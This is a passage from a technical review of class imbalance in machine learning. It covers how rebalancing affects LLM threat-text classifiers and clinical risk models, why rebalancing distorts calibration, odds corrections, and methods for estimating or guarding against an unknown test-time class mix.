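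For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best web share in the trial run differed by 85 percentage points from the best share in the full run. The best trial mixture was at least 85% WikiText, while the best full-run mixture was at most 15%. Shrinking WikiText by the same factor as the trial run, 16, keeps the number of repeats the same as in the full run. This cut the gap to 10 points, but for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, it raised the gap from 25 points to 55.

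Zhou and colleagues measured loss only on held-out WikiText, but training only on WikiText to match would have been a serious mistake in the full run. As in the regression theory for limited data, the best weight on a scarce group can be far below its share of the test data. Chen, Murray and colleagues limit repetition directly when they optimise the mixture, and report that this changes the chosen shares considerably without reducing performance.

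### Detecting life-threatening texts

Rare classes are again a problem when a language model is fine-tuned as a classifier. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, combined 915 threatening texts with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 harmless ones from one of two sources to make six data sets. They held out a random 10% for testing and up-sampled the threatening texts in the rest until the two classes were equal in number. They compared older text classifiers with BERT and three language models of about 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for ten epochs by training small added matrices.

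The table covers the four imbalanced sets. Its counts are for the set with 5,000 harmless texts from the first source and were calculated from the published scores. F1 combines the share of threats found with the share of alarms that are correct. TF-IDF, GloVe and LSI are older ways to turn text into numbers.

| Model | Threats found, of 93: plain | Up-sampled | False alarms, of 499: plain | Up-sampled | Mean F1, four sets: plain | Up-sampled |
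|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 42 | 43 | 15 | 15 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| GloVe | 19 | 40 | 4 | 17 | 31.9 | 52.1 |
| LSI | 25 | 61 | 9 | 71 | 43.1 | 57.2 |
| BERT | 46 | 78 | 16 | 113 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| Gemma | 47 | 51 | 26 | 43 | 66.9 | 60.0 |
| Mistral | 75 | 55 | 11 | 9 | 86.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama-2 | 70 | 73 | 9 | 15 | 87.4 | 87.2 |

Up-sampling helped most of the older classifiers, mainly by making them raise more alarms. BERT detected 32 more threats but also raised 97 more false alarms. The test data had the same class mix as the training data, so the odds correction would involve no rebalancing, and lowering the alarm threshold after training might have had much the same effect as up-sampling. Up-sampling hardly changed Llama-2's results, which makes sense if few of the texts were ambiguous to it.

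Nguyen and colleagues conclude that up-sampling has little effect on the large models, but this is true only of Llama-2. With up-sampling, Mistral detected 20 fewer threats in the set shown, and Gemma detected 53 of 95 instead of 74 in the set with 10,000 harmless texts from the second source. A change in class shares cannot explain these losses, since up-sampling should make a model more likely to flag a text as a threat. Overfitting is a possible cause, because over ten epochs of up-sampling a model is trained on each threatening text about 55 times in the first case and 110 times in the second. But the paper has no loss curves or repeated runs that could distinguish overfitting from chance.

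The paper credits the large models' success to their "sophisticated architectures", but no experiment separates the effect of architecture from that of size or pretraining. It also reports no results for re-weighting, although its loss formula includes class weights. About a third of the threatening texts come from a collection that supplied none of the harmless ones, so a model could score well partly by recognising the source, and large models may be better at that.

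## Applied prediction, where the class mix in use must be measured or estimated

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer some event. Its test mix is the prevalence among the patients doctors use it on, which is often a few per cent and varies between hospitals. Doctors act on the probability itself, for example by referring every patient with a risk above 10% to a specialist, so the predicted risks must match the real ones as well as rank the patients correctly.

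Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people gives a patient a 50% risk in a clinic where 1% of patients are sick. The 50% means that patients like this one are as common among the sick as among the healthy. If they make up 10% of each group, a clinic with 10,000 patients has 10 of them among its 100 sick patients and 990 among its 9,900 healthy ones. The patient's real risk is therefore 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The odds correction gives the same answer by dividing the odds by 99. It also turns an output of 90% into 8.3% and an output of 99% into 50%.

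### Rebalanced logistic regression

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this inflation on simulated patients. Their 24 scenarios had 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and an event such as a diagnosis in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. For each scenario they drew 2,000 training sets. They fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to versions balanced by down-sampling, up-sampling or SMOTE, then tested every model on 100,000 new patients.

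The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to every predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average. It should be zero, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high. Without rebalancing, the median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03. The table compares the medians after rebalancing with the shift expected from the odds correction.

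| Patients with the event | Median intercept after rebalancing | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.85 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.20 |
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.60 |

An intercept of −4.6 means that the predicted odds are 99 times too high. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC. Down-sampling often lowered the AUC, especially with rare events and many predictors. With 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, down-sampling leaves about 25 patients with the event and 25 without.

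The same paper analyses real data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, 20% of whom had a malignant one. Every model had an AUC of about 0.79 or 0.80, but rebalancing lowered the calibration intercept from about 0.05 to between −1.3 and −1.5. With a 50% cut-off, ordinary logistic regression correctly classified 31% of the cancers and 96% of the benign tumours. Lowering its cut-off to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect on classification as rebalancing. Either way, the models correctly classified 69% to 75% of the cancers and 74% to 78% of the benign tumours.

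Van den Goorbergh and colleagues judged whether the models would help doctors by computing their net benefit, which is the number of patients rightly selected for treatment minus a penalty for those wrongly selected. The penalty grows with the risk threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary one. At thresholds of 30% or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better. This is because, by the odds correction, an output of 30% from these models corresponds to a real risk of about 9%, so a doctor who meant to treat only high-risk patients would treat many low-risk ones.

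### Other algorithms and real patients

Rebalancing can also inflate the risks predicted by methods more flexible than logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, ran similar simulations with six algorithms, including random forests (averages of many decision trees), XGBoost and support vector machines. When 20% of patients had the event, every kind of rebalancing inflated the predicted risks, except up-sampling with a random forest. On real intensive-care records, the up-sampled forest also overestimated the risk of death.

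When the event rate was only 2%, rebalancing improved the AUC of random forests and support vector machines but lowered that of XGBoost. Models trained without rebalancing did not always estimate risk well either. In the main scenario, each training set had about 36 events, and the calibration of these models was right on average but varied widely between training sets.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested the same remedies on real data by retraining published risk models on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients, changing only the class mix. The median change in AUC was between −0.01 and −0.002. The table gives Brier scores for five of the data sets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The "same risk for all" column gives the score of a useless model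 that assigns every patient the overall event rate.

| Task and model | Event rate | Same risk for all | Original data | Up-sampling | Down-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.162 | 0.184 | 0.043 |
| Death from sepsis, boosted trees | 7.4% | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.225 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
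| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 0.120 | 0.098 | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.160 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care, random forest | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.118 | 0.020 |

Most of the rebalanced models scored worse than the useless model, though they ranked patients about as well as the originals. In the last row, down-sampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, which emphasizes the rare class, from 0.22 to 0.19. The original forest in that row was also badly calibrated, and its predictions were far too extreme.

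In one of the ten data sets, on cardiovascular death, SMOTE improved the Brier score from the original model's 0.201 to 0.176. The original model's calibration intercept was −3.30, about what full rebalancing would produce at that event rate. Its training may therefore have already included balancing weights, though the paper doesn't mention any.

The kind of rebalancing matters for tree-based models. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measures the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, on five public data sets. Down-sampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395 on a data set with an imbalance ratio of 70, whereas SMOTE raised it by 0.009 on average. The simpler explanation for the damage from down-sampling is that it shifts the odds by a factor of 70, though the paper mainly blames the small training sets that remain. The paper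 also finds that correcting the odds repairs the damage, even though the correction adds no data.

### A reply, and the case for rebalancing

*A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* is partly a reply to van den Goorbergh and colleagues. It criticises them for studying only logistic regression on tabular data with a fixed cut-off of 50%, although they also used a cut-off equal to the event rate. The reply tuned every model's cut-off on validation data and compared F1 scores. Logistic regression did best without rebalancing, as in the earlier study. For a random forest predicting deaths in intensive care, F1 rose from 0.755 to 0.764 with up-sampling and 0.770 with re-weighting. For BERT classifying sentences about drug side effects, F1 rose from 0.743 to 0.780 with up-sampling and 0.758 with re-weighting.

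These gains are about as large as the variation between the five runs, and up-sampling lowered BERT's AUC from 0.970 to 0.953. The reply also includes no measure of calibration. It is therefore evidence that rebalancing may help somewhat when a flexible model only has to output a label, and this doesn't conflict with the finding that rebalancing distorts probabilities.

Larger benchmarks support rebalancing mostly for weak learners. The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites a comparison by Kovács on 104 data sets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. In the survey's own benchmark, which used 110 data sets and six learners, SMOTE beat unmodified training on AUC in only half of the comparisons and worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636. With random forests and boosted trees, tuning the cut-off balanced the two classes' accuracies better than SMOTE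 did.

For the survey, AI agents also searched the medical literature for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling (up-sampling or SMOTE). Of the 14 studies they found, nine reported worse calibration with oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results. The count is rough because the agents used only titles and abstracts.

### How often practitioners rebalance

*What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviews 190 studies, published between 2013 and June 2023, that used machine learning to predict the results of surgery. In 131 of them, fewer than 20% of patients had the event being predicted. Of those 131 studies, 45 resampled the data, 11 weighted the rare class more heavily and 75 did neither. Doing neither was probably the better choice if the aim was an accurate risk, though the reviewers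 regard it as neglecting a problem. Only 39 of the 190 studies reported calibration, so in most cases a reader can't tell how far off the predicted risks were.

Some developers have since changed their practice. The model *IHIT-BED* uses blood-cell measurements to detect bacteria in the blood of emergency patients, and only 6.56% of the patients in its training data had positive results. Its developers left the data unbalanced because rebalancing had been reported to harm calibration. Under the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI, developers of clinical models who rebalance should now explain why and how, and report any recalibration.

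Rebalancing the test data as well distorts the share of a model's alarms that are correct. Of the 110 applied papers read in full for the SMOTE survey, 46 reported results calculated on resampled test data. Suppose a model detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. On an evenly balanced test set, 89% of its alarms are correct, but at a prevalence of 1%, only 7.5% are.

The same arithmetic applies to security. In the experiments on threatening texts described earlier, Llama-2 found 70 of 93 threats and raised 9 false alarms on 499 harmless texts. After up-sampling, it found 73 threats and raised 15 false alarms. If one text in 10,000 were a threat, a million texts would contain 100 threats. At those rates, Llama-2 would find about 75 of them and raise 18,000 false alarms without up-sampling, and find 78 and raise 30,000 with it. The difference between the two versions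 is based on only a few errors, but with either one, more than 99% of the alarms would be false.

### Repairing the predicted risks

A practitioner who has already rebalanced the data can often correct the resulting miscalibration. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted only the intercept of each model on the original unbalanced training data, which brought the median calibration intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03. The odds correction requires no refitting. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derive such a correction for models trained on balanced data in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. In their simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, it generally improved calibration and left the AUC unchanged.

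These repairs move every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so they can't fix predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. Carriero and colleagues refitted the intercepts using the validation patients' outcomes, which a practitioner would not have. Even then, rebalanced models were rarely better calibrated than models trained without rebalancing. SMOTE also violates the odds correction's assumption that only the class shares have changed, because its artificial examples change the distribution of inputs within the rare class.

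Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, show that the odds correction can also fail for random forests. They predicted wildfires caused by people in part of Alberta. Each training record covered one 10-kilometre square on one day, and only 0.06% of the records had a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the fire-free records, varied how many predictors the trees could choose from at each split, and corrected the odds each time. Neither setting should then affect the total number of fires predicted, but the largest total was more than 40% above the smallest.

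Part of the reason is that the correction is very sensitive to small changes in outputs near 100%. If training keeps 3% of the common class, an output of 95.2% becomes 37.3%, and an output of 98.4% becomes 64.9%. A setting that makes the forest's outputs slightly more extreme therefore greatly changes the corrected risks. Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction instead, by fitting a flexible curve from the model's outputs to the real outcomes. The labelled data for this are usually available, because a practitioner can set aside a random part of the original data before down-sampling.

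### Five states of knowledge about the test mix

So far the prevalence has been known. The table orders the possible situations from the most knowledge to the least.

| What the practitioner knows | Example | Suitable remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix, because someone fixed it | Benchmark with equal test classes | Rebalance or correct the odds for that mix | The score does not carry over to other mixes |
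| The mix, from measurement | Hospital with records of past diagnoses | Train on the original data and correct the odds for the measured prevalence | Prevalence differs between sites or changes later |
| Unlabelled data from the place of use | New hospital's patients before diagnosis | Estimate the mix, then correct the odds | The classes themselves have changed |
| A plausible range | Prevalence between 1% and 5% | Worst-case training over that range, or a correction for one mix within it | The true mix lies outside the range |
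| Nothing | New disease or new market | Guard against every mix, or report the evidence without a prevalence | Lower accuracy on the likely mixes |

When the mix is measured, the correction is often small. In *IHIT-BED*, 6.56% of training patients were positive, compared with 5.2% in one of the test groups. Correcting for this difference multiplies the predicted odds by 0.78, so a predicted risk of 20% would become 16% if nothing else differed between the groups.

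One overall prevalence may not be enough, though. Suppose two hospitals of equal size have prevalences of 1% and 9%. Correcting for the average of 5% makes the predicted odds about five times too high at the first and about half what they should be at the second. In an example from *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, one of two sites deliberately selected notes that mention drug abuse for the training data, and later sends its ordinary notes, which mention it much less often. A model that has learned to recognise the site will keep overestimating there, even if nothing changes at the other. The practitioner then needs to measure the prevalence and correct for it separately at each site.

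### Estimating the mix from unlabelled data

A new hospital may have thousands of patient records before it has any confirmed diagnoses. If label shift holds, the model's predictions on those records can be used to estimate the prevalence. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) does this with a confusion matrix, which shows how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class.

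Suppose that on labelled held-out data the model flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and that it flags 2,600 of 10,000 patients at the new hospital. If b is the share of sick patients there, then 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.26, so b is 10%. With more classes there is one equation for each class, and they have a single solution if the confusion matrix is invertible. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, because the matrix accounts for its errors. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the model with class weights based on the estimated mix.

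The other classic method, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, uses the predicted probabilities. It is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates two steps until the estimate stops changing:

1. Correct every predicted probability for the current estimate of the class shares.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over the new data, and use the result as the next estimate.

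Suppose the same model was trained on balanced data, so that it gives flagged patients an 80% risk and the others 20%. The estimated share of positive cases starts at the training share, 50%. Averaging the risks over the 2,600 flagged and 7,400 other patients gives 35.6%. Correcting each patient's odds for that new share and averaging again gives 26.9%, and the next two rounds give 21.7% and 18.5%. The estimate is 11.9% after ten rounds and eventually converges to 10%.

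EM uses the confidence of each prediction, so it can be more precise than a count of flags, but it needs a calibrated model. If the network's logits were twice as large as they should be, it would give the two groups of patients risks of 94% and 6%, and EM would estimate 23%. The confusion matrix would still give 10%, because overconfidence doesn't change which patients the model flags.

Both methods fail when the data within a class change. Suppose a different scanner at the new hospital leads the model to flag 25% of healthy patients instead of 20%. It then flags 30.5% of all patients, and both methods estimate the prevalence at 17.5% when it is actually 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right, because both assume that healthy patients look the same as before. The flags don't reveal the mistake either, because any flagged share between 20% and 80% matches some possible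 prevalence.

The problem is worse for rare diseases. At a true prevalence of 1%, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 20% to 21% raises the estimate to 2.7%. Random error also matters more. With 10,000 unlabelled patients, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, even if the confusion matrix is exactly right. Diagnosing a random sample of about 220 patients would give the same precision without assuming label shift. A small labelled sample is therefore usually the better choice for a rare class, where one can be obtained.

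With many classes, the estimates can do more harm than good, as in the ImageNet-LT experiments described earlier.

### Guarding against a range of mixes

A practitioner who knows only a range for the class mix can limit worst-case training to that range. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2021) trains against the worst class mix within a chosen KL divergence of the training mix. The method works much like group DRO with the classes as groups, plus a penalty that keeps the class weights near the training mix.

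On the 900/100 data, limiting the divergence to 0.044 allows the share of Bs to vary between 2.4% and 20%. Over that range, the three models compared earlier, 1/30, 8/12 and 11/11, have worst error rates of 6.8%, 8.8% and 11%. Minimizing the worst error over this range therefore selects the 1/30 model, which has the lowest error of the three at every mix in the range. Minimizing it over all possible mixes would instead select 11/11, even though that model has the highest error throughout the range.

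With two classes, special training may be unnecessary. The average loss changes linearly with the share of Bs, so the worst mix in a range is always at one end. For a flexible model trained on log loss, it is usually the end closer to an even split, where the outcome is most uncertain. Guarding against a prevalence of 1% to 5% then means correcting the odds for 5%. The patient whose risk was 50% under the balanced model now gets 5%, which is five times too high if the true prevalence is 1%. A practitioner who thinks 1% and 5% are equally likely, and wants the lowest expected loss, should correct for their average, 3%. Worst-case training over a range is more useful with many classes, where the worst mix is hard to identify in advance.

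Curi and colleagues suggest up-sampling first and then using CVaR with a large α, which gives another narrow set. After up-sampling to an even mix, α = 0.8 lets either class grow to at most 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the data. On the original 900/100 data, the same α would allow at most 12.5% Bs. The starting mix can also be uneven. For example, the largest α that covers a range from 5% to 20% Bs is 0.87, with the Bs up-sampled to 17.4%.

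CVaR also guards against changes within each class, though with α = 0.87 it only covers cases where a kind of example becomes up to 15% more common. At this setting, it pushes predictions towards 50% weakly. By the formula given earlier, a model that gives the same confidence to every answer and is wrong 5% of the time should be 94.3% confident under CVaR, compared with 95% under the average loss. Curi and colleagues' tests did not vary the width of the range systematically.

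### No information about the mix

If nothing is known about the class mix in use, the practitioner can train for the worst class, as group DRO does, and accept that the 11/11 model is less accurate on moderate mixes.

Developers can also leave the prevalence out of a risk model's output. For a well-calibrated model trained on balanced data, the predicted odds equal the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common such patients are among the sick as among the healthy. An output of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. A clinic that later measures a prevalence of 2% can multiply 9 by its own odds of 1 to 49 and get a risk of 16%. A clinic with a prevalence of 20% gets 69%. This works only if the developer labels the output as a likelihood ratio, because a doctor who reads the 90% as a risk will make the error that van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured.
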